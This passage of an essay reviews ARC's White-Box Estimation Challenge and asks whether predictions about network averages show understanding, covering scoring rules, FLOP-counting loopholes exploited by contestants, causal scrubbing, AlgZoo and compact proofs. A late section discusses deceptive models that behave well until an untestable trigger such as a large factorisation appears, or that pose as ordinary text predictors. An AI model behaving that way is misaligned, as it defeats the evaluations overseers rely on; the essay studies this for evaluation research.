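| Budget per network in passes | 64,850 | 64,850 | 65,536 |

The network sizes and budgets come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The networks grew 32-fold over the contest, but the cap stayed at about 65,000 passes. The reference averages in Phase 1 took about 15,000 times as much computation as the cap allowed, or roughly a billion passes per network.

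This cap is generous. With 65,000 passes, sampling could estimate the accuracy of a 90%-accurate classifier with a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points, so contestants had to be extremely accurate to beat it.

Contestants could use as much compute as they liked to prepare. They couldn't store the answers, because the networks used to decide the prizes would not exist until the entries had been submitted. They could only prepare for random networks in general, and one contestant trained an estimator on 499,000 of them.

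### How the score treats different methods

For each network, the score is

mean squared error × max(0.1, *C*/*B*),

where *C* is the computation the program used and *B* is the budget. AIcrowd's *Scoring Model* averages this over all the networks, and lower is better. A program that halves its computation without losing accuracy therefore halves its score, until it is using only 10% of the budget. Beyond that, further savings don't count.

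Suppose a sampler could afford *K* passes but uses *k* of them, and one pass has variance *v*. The error is *v*/*k* and the multiplier is *k*/*K*, so the score is

(*v*/*k*) × (*k*/*K*) = *v*/*K*.

The number of passes cancels out of the score, so someone who samples 6,500 inputs can expect the same score as someone who samples 65,000. Below 10% of the budget, the multiplier stops falling while the error keeps rising, so the score gets worse.

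*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is a contestant's survey of the methods that other contestants published. Its author used a language model to help with the survey, and most of the figures are contestants' own measurements. One contestant put the variance of a pass in Phase 1 at about 0.0405, which implies a score of 6.2 × 10^−7 for plain sampling. The grader's sampling comparison averaged 6.47 × 10^−7.

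A deterministic method, which gives the same answer every time, gains more from the multiplier. If it uses a tenth of the budget or less, its score is a tenth of its error. AIcrowd published results for two simple versions of cumulant propagation on the 8-layer networks. The last row of this table is a calculation for comparison:

| Method | Cost in passes | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
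| Predict zero for every neuron | 0 | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| Mean propagation | 2.6 | 7.5 × 10^−4 | 7.5 × 10^−5 |
| Covariance propagation | 385 | 3.7 × 10^−5 | 3.7 × 10^−6 |
| Plain sampling | 64,850 | 2.6 × 10^−6 | 2.6 × 10^−6 |

The last row's figure, 2.6 × 10^−6, is the variance of one pass divided by 64,850. The weights are scaled to keep the average squared output of a neuron near 1. The means account for 0.83 of that, which is the error of predicting zero, so the variance of one pass is about 0.17.

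With 385 passes, sampling would have an error of about 4.4 × 10^−4. Covariance propagation is 12 times as accurate for the same computation, yet it scores slightly worse than plain sampling because it uses 0.6% of the budget but is scored as if it used 10%. If the minimum multiplier were 0.01 instead of 0.1, covariance propagation would score 3.7 × 10^−7 and win easily. But some minimum is necessary, since without one a program could predict zero, do no computation and get a perfect score. An examiner who combines error and computation into one number has to decide where to set this minimum, and should also publish the two separately.

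The score also favours mixing a small sample with a calculation that needs little compute. Suppose a calculation takes almost no compute and is as accurate as 6,500 passes. Combining it with 6,500 sampled passes gives the accuracy of 13,000, which halves the score. Combining it with 65,000 sampled passes improves the score by only 9%. The contestant trim_qewas found that with 64 times the budget, the best mixture gave the calculation no weight.

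If a program goes over the budget on a network, the grader replaces its predictions for that network with zeros and sets the multiplier to 1. In Phase 1, this penalty on one network would add about 0.96 to the total, or 0.019 to the average over 50 networks. The best score with a published method was about 200,000 times smaller. One contestant therefore left out about 15% of the available inputs to keep a safety margin for networks that took more computation than usual.

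### Why sampling did well in Phase 1

In the warm-up, the leading entries appear to have been variants of ARC's third-order cumulant method combined with small trained networks. Phase 1 made the networks four times as deep, and AIcrowd reports that the best methods there tended to be variations of sampling. These are some of the public scores in jamesrahenry's survey:

| Method | Score (× 10^−7) | Improvement on plain sampling |
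|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer estimates using means and covariances | about 9 | 0.7 times |
| Plain sampling | 6.47 | 1 |
| 20,000 points on a regular lattice | 3.33 | 1.9 times |
| Evenly spread inputs of another kind (Sobol points) | 1.46 | 4.4 times |
| Fixed set of 66,048 inputs, skipping inactive neurons | 0.97 | 6.7 times |
| The same fixed set, with an analytic correction | 0.91 | 7.1 times |
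| First place on the public leaderboard, method unpublished | 0.18 | 35 times |

The simplest improvements reduce the variance of sampling. A program can run each input together with its opposite, so that some of their errors cancel, or it can use quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spaces the inputs evenly. One contestant got a 1.73-fold gain from quasi-Monte Carlo sampling.

Others save computation by using a short trial run to find neurons that never fire, then leaving them out of later calculations. Neurons that always fire are also easy to handle, because ReLU leaves their input unchanged. One contestant also cut neurons that fired only occasionally, which doubled the error because some of them strongly affected later layers.

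Several teams replaced random inputs with a fixed set. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles the output, so a program can average over the input's length exactly and needs to sample only its direction. The teams used 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions, together with their opposites, for a total of 66,048. Directions from different groups meet at the same angle, apart from sign, so the set covers the space very evenly. Its regular structure also makes the first layer quick to compute.

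Kellen Heraty, one of these contestants, proved that for an idealised network of infinite width, no fixed set of the same size or smaller can do more than about 0.023% better than this one, provided that its weights aren't negative. Further gains in accuracy therefore have to come from adapting the inputs or their weights to the network, or from combining them with another estimate.

Team Puffi took the second approach. Their program calculates the average outputs at layer 9 analytically and compares them with the averages from its fixed inputs. If the fixed inputs overstate the activity at layer 9, they probably also distort the final averages in a predictable way, so the program subtracts part of that distortion. This reduced the squared error by 17.6% and helped on 34 of 50 networks. The gain depends on the analytic estimate being more accurate than the fixed-input averages at that layer,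 so the correction becomes unreliable if applied too late in the network.

### What went wrong over 32 layers

Layer-by-layer estimates make a small error at each step, mainly because they simplify the distributions that pass from one layer to the next. With weights on this scale, an error in the means stays about the same size through later layers, so errors from 32 layers add up. According to trim_qewas, about 95% of the error at a given step came from the step before.

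Tracking more cumulants didn't solve this. jamesrahenry reports that ARC's third-order method brought a 46-fold gain at four layers but only 1.3-fold at 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

Correcting individual steps often made the final answer worse, because the errors in successive layers partly cancel. When trim_qewas replaced the calculated variances with the true ones, the answer became 8.5 times worse. Supplying both the true means and the true covariances at every layer gave a score of 5.5 × 10^−8, nearly 12 times better than plain sampling. The method can thus be very accurate if its means and covariances are corrected at every layer, but nobody published a way to make those corrections from the weights alone.

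Which method is more accurate depends on the network's width as well as its depth. jamesrahenry compared the basic layer-by-layer method with plain sampling at equal computation, about 500 passes, and found them about equally accurate on networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. With 64 neurons per layer, sampling was already more accurate at 24 layers, while with 1,024 it didn't catch up until 48 layers or more. But a sampler in the contest could use the rest of its 65,000 passes to reduce its error further, while the layer-by-layer method could not.

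### What the leaders did not publish

One contestant looked through 1,405 graded entries and found 864 that scored better than their own. Nearly all of the 864 lacked a description of the method. This is unsurprising, since most of the prize money depends on the score and publishing a method helps rivals.

For a time, two entries had scores of 9.5 × 10^−11 and 1.5 × 10^−9, hundreds or thousands of times better than plain sampling. A final public rescoring removed both, and jamesrahenry notes that nobody had explained how they worked. The entry that then took first place, with a score of 1.8 × 10^−8, remained after the rescoring, but nobody has explained how it works either.

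One plausible way to get such a score is to find the best weights for the 129 groups of directions on each network. Another contestant did this using the true answers and removed about 96% of the error. Most of the gain remained when that contestant fitted the weights on some neurons and applied them to others. The hard part is finding these weights without the answers. jamesrahenry suspects that the leader managed it, which would be a real discovery about how to use a network's own weights. The score could also come from a flaw in the grading, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

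### Counting operations fairly

ARC warned at the start that contestants could hack the program that counts FLOPs. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) describes several ways in which they got computation too cheaply without tampering with the counter:

- A multiplication of 64-bit numbers cost the same as one of 32-bit numbers, so contestants packed two small numbers into one large one and got two results for the price of one. AIcrowd doubled the price of 64-bit arithmetic.
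- Copying and looking up data was free, so contestants could build large tables and replace calculations with lookups. AIcrowd began to charge for both.
- The grader converted time spent outside the counter into FLOPs at 100 billion per second, roughly the speed of one processor core. But programs had access to 16 virtual processors, and some contestants brought their own numerical software to run sampling there. AIcrowd restricted them to one physical core.

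The last change didn't fully fix the undercounting. In a reply, the contestant thylinao estimated that a modern core can do 150 to 200 billion operations per second on this kind of task, so work outside the counter still counted against the budget at only half to two thirds of the normal rate. Another contestant, mliston, disclosed that the multiplications in one matrix operation were counted but the additions were not, and that their own best public score had relied on this.

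Some ways around the compute budget have no clean fix. For example, contestants can pack 32 yes-or-no values into a single number and process them all at once, using 1/32 of the usual counted compute. The counter can't distinguish such a number from an ordinary one. AIcrowd allows the technique, but ARC may re-evaluate or disqualify an entry that uses it mainly to get more samples than the budget should permit.

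These loopholes help samplers most, because a sampler can use any amount of undercounted computation to improve its accuracy, while a deterministic method with a fixed number of steps gains much less. Undercounting an operation therefore weakens the comparison that the cap is meant to make possible. In Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all numerical work outside the counter and gave each program 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping. It still planned to correct any further counting errors and regrade the affected entries before teams chose their final submissions.

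I think an examiner should expect to revise the rules for counting compute and should keep every submission in a form that can be run again. Teams also need a way to appeal automatic rejections. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 submission selection & Phase 2 Launch date* (2026) let teams nominate an entry that the filters had rejected if they believed its use of unmetered time was legitimate.

### Public networks and fresh ones

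During Phase 1, the grader ran every entry on 50 public networks and 50 private ones. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the contestant marius_binner pointed to an entry that used the same number of FLOPs on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. That would be very unlikely if the program treated both groups alike. AIcrowd later confirmed that some entries were fitted to the public networks and used their names and ID numbers.

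The rules allowed this, but it wouldn't help anyone win. Each team could put forward two entries, and prizes would depend only on how these did on a newly generated set of networks. AIcrowd planned to make that set large enough to tell close competitors apart.

The 50 networks in the public leaderboard's test set were also unusually easy. The contestant keenanpepper drew 20,000 random sets from a larger collection of networks, and only 0.19% of those sets had an average error as low as the leaderboard set's. The hardest networks in the larger collection accounted for about 36% of its total error, and none of them were in the leaderboard set. Because a few hard networks can account for much of the average squared error, a method's score on 50 networks may be a poor guide to its score on the next 50.

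The contest used random networks, so it could generate new ones freely. An examiner testing how well a developer understands one trained model can't do this and has to draw new inputs or new classes of input instead. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, an instance-level contest at Stanford, keeps secret the recorded answers that contestants have to predict.

Trained networks would have raised another difficulty, because contestants could have trained many networks of the same kind beforehand and fitted a model to predict the averages from the weights. That model might have been more accurate than a careful analysis of the network, and the computation used to build it wouldn't have counted towards the cap. Random networks have little structure for such a model to learn, so they are a cleaner test of estimation methods, but they leave out most of what people want to know about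 trained ones.

### A different shape and a prize for ideas

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, to help methods like cumulant propagation. The ratio of layers to width, *L*/*n*, fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64. If the error of a *K*th-order estimate grows like (*L*/*n*)^*K*, as Wu and colleagues conjectured, the error of a third-order estimate should shrink about 500-fold.

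The new shape also makes the fixed sets of inputs less effective. A complete set for width *n* has *n*² + 2*n* directions, which is 66,048 for a width of 256 but about 1.05 million for a width of 1,024. The larger set is 16 times the budget, so contestants could use only part of it.

Changing the shape of the network can therefore change which kind of method wins, even when the cap in passes stays the same. A ranking on one shape is weak evidence of the ranking on another, so an examiner comparing methods should test several shapes, preferably chosen before seeing the results. ARC had good research reasons to give mechanistic methods a better chance, but their loss in Phase 1 would still count even if they won Phase 2.

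Phase 2 closed on 17 October. According to a contestant's post on AIcrowd's forum, the organisers were due to announce the winners on 15 November. A search in early December 2026 found no final results for either phase, so the Phase 1 scores here are public scores, which may change when the entries are scored on the fresh networks.

The highest scores earn $40,000 in Phase 1 and $80,000 in Phase 2, split among the top three. Under ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), a separate prize of $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 goes to the method that most improves ARC's understanding of how to estimate averages from weights. ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, and indecipherable code written by a language model. Contestants may use language models as much as they like, but they must say how much they used them and mark any explanation of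 their own code that they haven't checked.

ARC expects to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for the one in which new mechanistic ideas improved the score most. This requires comparing each program with a version that lacks the new idea. For example, keenanpepper's program, which estimated the averages without sampling, used 61% of its computation on an elaborate trained component. When keenanpepper removed the component, the predictions hardly changed, and the score would have been 1.3 times better. A reader who saw only the design and the score could easily have credited the component with the result.

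## Which kind of prediction shows understanding

Whether the makers of the leading entry in Phase 1 of the contest understood the networks depends partly on what "understand" means.

A person who grasps a network's mechanism can say which steps it takes and why those steps lead to its output. An algorithm may exploit the network's structure by using facts about the weights to reach an answer with less computation, even if no person could follow the algorithm. ARC wants algorithms of this kind, and describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability". A compressed model, such as a surrogate, may predict the network's behavior without giving anyone a reason for the predictions.

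Third-order cumulant propagation exploits structure, but it tracks 2.8 million numbers per layer at width 256, which nobody could read. A person may also predict well from a false picture of the mechanism. Hubinger defends such pictures in *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, because people can derive predictions from a specific guess but not from "something more complicated". Hubinger advises building several independent guesses and trusting a prediction more if they agree on it.

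*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any description simpler than the network itself must be wrong somewhere, where a network's complexity is the length of the shortest program that reproduces its outputs. That program may be much shorter than the list of weights, and the theorem does not establish how often a simpler description is wrong. Still, an examiner who asks for simple explanations should expect some wrong predictions about individual inputs.

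### Averages that hide wrong explanations

Suppose a forecaster in the running example expects 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs to fail, but picks the wrong 1,000. Their predicted accuracy of 90% is exactly right, but they have misjudged 2,000 inputs. Someone who answered "correct" for every input would misjudge only 1,000, although their implied accuracy of 100% would be 10 points too high. Predictions for groups can also be wrong when the overall accuracy is right. For example, a forecaster who swaps the accuracies of the two halves, predicting 81% on the easy inputs and 99% on the hard ones, still gets 90% overall.

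Interpretability researchers have met this problem when testing their explanations of networks. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a claim about which activations a tester can swap without changing the network's behaviour. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a component that supposedly detects even numbers. If the explanation is right, replacing the component's activation on one even number with its activation on another should leave the output unchanged. In practice, testers often make all the swaps an explanation allows and check whether the network's average loss has changed.

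*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a wrong explanation that passes the test. The input is two bits, and the right answer is 1 if they differ. The network outputs the first bit, so it is right half the time. According to the explanation, the network outputs the second bit. If that were true, the first bit wouldn't matter, so the tester replaces it with a random one. The network's answers are now random but still right half the time. The average loss hasn't changed, so the explanation gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about the output on half the inputs.

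This network is no better than guessing, but the problem also affects more accurate networks. One such network adds up a list whose last number is always +1 or −1. Its answer is always 2 too high, while random answers would be off by 6 on average. The proposed explanation is that the network doesn't use the last number. When the tester randomly replaces that number with +1 or −1, the error stays at 2 half the time, falls to 0 a quarter of the time and rises to 4 a quarter of the time, so the average error is still 2.

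Causal scrubbing did well when the network made no mistakes. The researchers took a program that adds four digits correctly and wrote 24 explanations that differed in the order of the additions. The more of the order an explanation got wrong, the worse its score. Cancellation can occur only when the network makes errors, because only then can a swap improve some answers while spoiling others. The researchers recommend looking at the loss on each input instead of the average. The drawback is that part of a network's behaviour may be little more than noise, which an explanation of every output would also have to account for.

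uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases of three published explanations. Each explanation names a circuit, a small set of connections inside a language model that supposedly does one task. In the first task, the model reads a sentence such as "Afterwards, Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a necklace to" and has to continue with "Anna". To test a circuit, they fed every connection outside it with activations from an unrelated input, then measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. They did this for a million pairs of inputs per task:

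| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives the object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Name the next parameter in a description of some code | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Complete a year with a later one | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The means are high partly because this test was harsher than earlier ones, which swapped in sentences that differed only in the names. For the first task, the worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. An average over many objects would hardly show this. For the third task, the circuit's top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. The misses came from pairing sentences whose year, such as 1794, leaves few possible answers with sentences where nearly any year would do, and someone who understood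 the circuit could have predicted that.

An examiner can report a high percentile of a forecaster's errors as well as their mean. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent inputs are enough to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, and that about 31,000 are enough for the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence.

Some extreme errors come from the way researchers measure them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examine a common error score that divides the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect and takes the distance from 1. If a change of input moves the model's output by 1 percentage point and the circuit's by 5, the score is 4, although the two effects differ by only 4 points. If the model's output moves by 80 points and the circuit's by 60, the score is only 0.25, although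 the difference is 20 points. They conclude that most of the extreme scores are harmless. An examiner who scores individual predictions should therefore avoid dividing by a quantity that can be close to zero.

A coarse test can also give an explanation credit for details it gets wrong. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, in which the model sees a sequence like A B C D … A B C and has to continue with D. A circuit lists particular connections, but many researchers test it by keeping every connection that leaves the listed components. This looser test raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

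The researchers had extracted the circuits using tokens of different rarity, and the circuits for rare and common tokens looked different. But stricter testing showed that each worked about as well on the other's tokens, and in all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared gave at least 99% of their performance. Two forecasters can therefore name different connections and be equally right about what the network does, so an examiner should compare their predictions rather than their circuit diagrams.

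### Exact outputs that don't matter

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, the rows of on-or-off cells that Finzi and colleagues later used to test language models. Stephen Wolfram had suggested that many such systems are computationally irreducible, meaning there's no faster way to find their state after a million steps than to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a forecaster could still predict them in less detail.

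They divided each row into blocks of *N* cells and replaced each block with a single value. Then they looked for a new rule that predicts the blocks without using the cells. If *f* is one step of the original rule, *g* is one step of the new rule and *C* replaces cells with block values, they required that for every starting row *a* and every number of steps *t*,

*C*(*f*^(*Nt*)(*a*)) = *g*^*t*(*C*(*a*)).

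Running the original for *N* steps and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and then running the new rule for one step.

Rule 146 produces rows that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block stays at 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. This happens because, under rule 146, three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row one step earlier. To predict whether a block will be all 1s after 300 steps, a forecaster only has to check whether the 603 cells centred on it are all 1s at the start.

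This prediction about a complicated system is correct but rarely interesting. If the starting cells are random, a block is all 1s after three steps in only one of 512 cases, so a forecaster who always says "not all 1s" will nearly always be right without knowing the rule. Rule 110 is a clearer example. It can carry out any computation, and it is the only one of these simple automata that researchers had proved irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld's simplest summary of it amounts to the fact that the pattern 01010 never appears after the first row.

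Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified 240 of the 256 automata in some way. They failed on the other 16, including Rule 30, and didn't know whether more computing power would have helped. Finzi and colleagues' models also made no progress on Rule 30.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's most useful example for an examiner is an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128. A forecaster can easily predict the digits without running the system, but can't predict the full cells that way. If only the digits matter, failing to predict the letters shouldn't count against the forecaster. A language model may be similar if its wording is unpredictable but something simpler determines whether it follows a dangerous instruction. Israeli and Goldenfeld's results show that a system can have predictable properties even when its full behavior is irreducible.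 One reader of Hubinger's post on mechanistic models argued that irreducibility leaves no alternative to running an AI agent and watching it. That may be true of the agent's exact actions, but it needn't be true of all its properties.

### AlgZoo

In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights that perform simple tasks. These networks are small enough to study completely, which makes them useful for testing how well people can predict a trained network's averages. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each of them reads the list one number at a time, updating a few hidden neurons as it goes, then scores every position and chooses the one with the highest score. The numbers in the list are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

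The smallest network ARC describes has 10 weights and two hidden neurons. It reads two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and has to pick the smaller one. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. Let Δ be its score for the second position minus its score for the first. The network is right if Δ is positive when *x*₀ is larger and negative when *x*₁ is larger.

Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so the inputs fall into six wedge-shaped regions, and in each of them Δ = *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁ for some positive *a*₀ and *a*₁. In four of the regions, the network is always right because the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, *a*₀ and *a*₁ are equal to within about one part in 2^11, so the network makes mistakes only in a thin sliver where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are almost the same. This sliver covers 1/(2π × 2^11) of the inputs, or about one in 13,000. A sampler would need tens of thousands of passes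 to estimate the accuracy this well, while ARC needed a few operations.

ARC also judges explanations by what it calls surprise accounting. This adds up how surprising each fact in the explanation is, then adds any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy once you know those facts. A fact that had a 50% chance of being true costs one bit, and a coincidence with a chance of one in 2^11 costs 11 bits. For this network, the sum is:

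| Fact in the explanation | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of four weights is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| *a*₀ and *a*₁ agree to one part in 2^11 in each of two regions | 22 |
| What remains unexplained about the accuracy | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. The idea is that training had to produce any unlikely coincidence that makes the network work, so a full explanation shouldn't need more coincidences than training put there. Training probably had to make *a*₀ and *a*₁ nearly equal, so ARC judges 40 bits plausible, though it has no exact figure for the optimisation. The only firm limit it gives is the number of bits in the weights, which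 would be 320 if each weight takes 32 bits.

Under this accounting, each case that an explanation checks adds to the total surprise. That was acceptable with six regions, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In a much deeper network, the surprise from checking them all would far exceed the number of bits in the weights, so ARC wouldn't count the result as understanding even if the estimate were exact.

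The next network has 32 weights and four hidden neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region is already too crude here. ARC's researchers found approximate symmetries between parts of the network, which let them check one case in place of several. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different amounts of computation and roughly match sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the first.

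The researchers learned enough about both networks to build a better version of each by hand. Their version of the first has weights of only +1 and −1 and never makes a mistake on the task. It is simpler than the trained network, but it mispredicts that network's output once in 13,000 inputs, which is the kind of error that a simpler description can't avoid.

**432 weights.** The largest of the three has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers worked out what five of the neurons do:

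- Neuron 2 holds the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent one.
- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the most recent number raises that maximum.
- Neurons 7, 6 and 1 hold the difference between a maximum and the most recent number. For neuron 7, the maximum covers all the numbers so far. Neuron 6 leaves out the second most recent number and neuron 1 leaves out the third most recent.

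These descriptions are approximate, and the maxima never go below zero. The descriptions make sense for the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. The researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima and is right 99% of the time.

Yet they couldn't turn this into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. The other 11 neurons mostly have dense connections to one another, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. They also had no way to deal with the errors in their approximate descriptions. These errors are larger for the more complicated neurons, and the accuracy depends on how often they add up to a wrong answer.

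We can roughly estimate how much the features alone help with prediction. A forecaster who assumed that the trained network is as accurate as the hand-built one would predict 99% accuracy and be off by 3.7 points. Sampling with 33 passes typically gives about the same error, and takes almost no computation for a network with 432 weights.

A reader of ARC's post found that the network gets every answer right if all the inputs except the largest two are set to zero, so its mistakes seem to come from interference by the other eight. In reply, the reader was asked to estimate the accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them by running the network. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network.

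This is strong evidence that a question about an average can be a demanding test of understanding. Researchers who could explain how five neurons work, and could build a better network, still estimated the average less accurately than a small sample did. But failing such a test is weak evidence that a forecaster knows nothing about the network. These researchers might have done well if a regulator had asked them which inputs the network tends to get wrong, or what happens when neuron 2 is switched off.

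### Shorter proofs

A compact proof also concerns an average, but it doesn't allow errors to cancel out. Gross and colleagues count an input as correct only if the proof shows that the network gets it right. A mistake in the explanation can therefore only lower the guaranteed accuracy.

Their networks read four numbers and output the largest. They give each number a weight, about 3.4 times higher for each step up in size, then copy the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest number dominates the result. Each part of this explanation can make the proof shorter. Because the network takes a weighted average, if it is right on 10, 10, 63, 7 and on 40, 40, 63, 7, along with a few similar inputs, it must also be right on 10, 40, 63, 7. A proof can therefore skip all inputs with four different numbers. Because the weight depends almost entirely on the number's size, the proof can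 be shorter still.

Gross and colleagues measured how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the quantities that someone would have to fill in by observation. Running the network on every input leaves about 2^30, the proof that checks each pathway separately leaves about 2^14, and the shorter proofs leave about 2^12 or 2^13. When they compared networks using proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that fit the explanation more closely. At a fixed cap, then, how tight the guarantee is partly reflects how accurate the explanation is.

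This helps an examiner because it doesn't depend on how anyone found the explanation. Hubinger wanted a standard of understanding with that property, and *Evaluating Explanations* describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate mechanistic explanations from any source.

The main difficulty is noise, the small error left by each approximation in a proof. Unless we know how these errors combine, we have to allow for the worst case. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the worst-case error for the matrices' product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens. ARC's mechanistic estimates are of this kind.

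Later work has made limited progress. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a more detailed explanation of networks that learned group operations gave a tighter guarantee for the same length of proof. The paper also shows how to derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activations in many layers into a shared set of features. Proofs would then not have to be written by hand for each network. But even for a language model with 33 million weights, the method gives useful guarantees only for single layers, not for the whole model.

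### Whether success carries over to the cases that matter

Examiners can only score predictions about behaviour they can elicit. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger therefore doubted that success at prediction would carry over to the dangerous cases. A deceptive model might behave well until it sees something its examiners can't supply, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. In follow-up comments, Hubinger adds that examiners need a guarantee about the worst case, because a standard based on average performance over a narrow set of inputs is little better than ordinary testing.

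Turner disagreed when they discussed the next-token test. He expected that predicting many kinds of prompt precisely enough would reveal an important part of the network's "pseudocode". Some dangerous networks would still pass, but Turner doubted that training would produce them, and he didn't find the factoring example plausible.

Hubinger asked Turner to imagine a very capable AI that pretends to be an ordinary predictor of web text. A forecaster can treat it as a nearly perfect text predictor and ignore everything else about it. Turner replied that the exact probabilities would probably reveal something about the underlying AI, but he was very unsure how much. He also accepted that 200 prompts might be consistent with many different algorithms. Finally, Hubinger argued that even if Turner had guessed right, nobody could declare a model safe based on a guess, and Turner agreed.

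Later evidence mostly supports Hubinger. Engineers have improved surrogates considerably without learning much about the networks they imitate. Even in models that aren't deceptive, knowledge gained from one kind of input doesn't always apply to another. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses different circuits for the same grammatical task when the wording follows a different template. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with those for the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that different connections can do the same job, so this doesn't prove that the model uses two methods. But a researcher who has tested an explanation on one template still can't assume that it holds for another.

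Turner's view does better when the network treats the original and changed cases alike. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, explanations from common tokens also worked for rare ones. To check that their method could have found a difference, the researchers trained six small networks to use two separate rules, and the method detected both. An examiner could run a similar check on forecasters by planting a hidden behaviour in a network and seeing whether forecasters who score well on ordinary questions also predict it. Hubinger notes that auditing games of this kind test a team's tools more than its understanding of a particular model, but they would still provide some evidence about transfer, where there is otherwise almost none.

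If developers can't predict their model's accuracy on classes of ordinary photographs, there's little reason to trust their predictions about inputs that nobody can test. Passing that test wouldn't establish that those predictions are reliable, though. Hubinger suggests two other signs of understanding. One is being able to explain every failure after it happens. The other is being able to correct a failure just by removing training data, which would require knowing what the model learned from each example.

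### Checks that separate the forecasters

Four checks can show how well a forecaster's knowledge carries over, which is what Chan wanted prediction tests to measure. The examiner can choose groups of inputs after preparation has ended, alter the network, shift the inputs away from the ones the forecaster has studied, or ask for predictions at several caps. Each of them catches some forecasters who lack understanding and misses others:

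| Forecaster | Groups chosen late | Altered network | Shifted inputs | Several caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls averages from earlier runs | Usually caught | Caught if the change matters | Caught if the shift matters | Error is the same at every cap |
| Samples during the test | Caught if there are many groups | Missed | Missed | Error halves when the cap is four times higher |
| Runs a surrogate | Usually missed | Caught if the change is unexpected | Sometimes caught | Error is the same once the cap covers the surrogate |
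| Has an explanation whose errors cancel out | Caught if the groups separate the errors | Often caught | Often caught | Missed |

Choosing the groups late is the simplest check, and it serves the same purpose for an examiner as the random context in ARC's principle. But the network's accuracy has to differ between the groups. The forecaster who picked the wrong 1,000 inputs will correctly expect about 90% accuracy on any random 500 inputs, so to catch the mistake the examiner has to separate the inputs by something relevant, such as weather or lighting. The most effective group is the one the forecaster has named. If the examiner asks which 1,000 inputs the classifier will get wrong and then runs it on those, it will get all of them right.

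An examiner can test whether a forecaster knows what a network's parts do by altering the network. Gross and colleagues' explanation implied that their networks make almost no use of the order of the numbers. When they removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on order, the average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. A forecaster who had only measured the accuracy would have had no reason to expect that. If changes to single parts would be too easy to anticipate, the examiner can add noise to all the weights, as ARC does to test its estimates. The noise must noticeably change the accuracy, or a forecaster could just repeat the figure for the original network.

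Changes of this kind can mislead the examiner too. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that replacing activations often puts a network into states it never reaches in normal use. One group of researchers found that such a change could produce the expected output through a normally dormant pathway, though others dispute how common this is. Later layers can also compensate for a part the examiner has switched off. A forecaster who understands the network in normal use might therefore fail, and one with a wrong explanation might pass. Swapping in activations from other real inputs is safer than setting them to zero, and the examiner should use many changes so that no single one decides the result.

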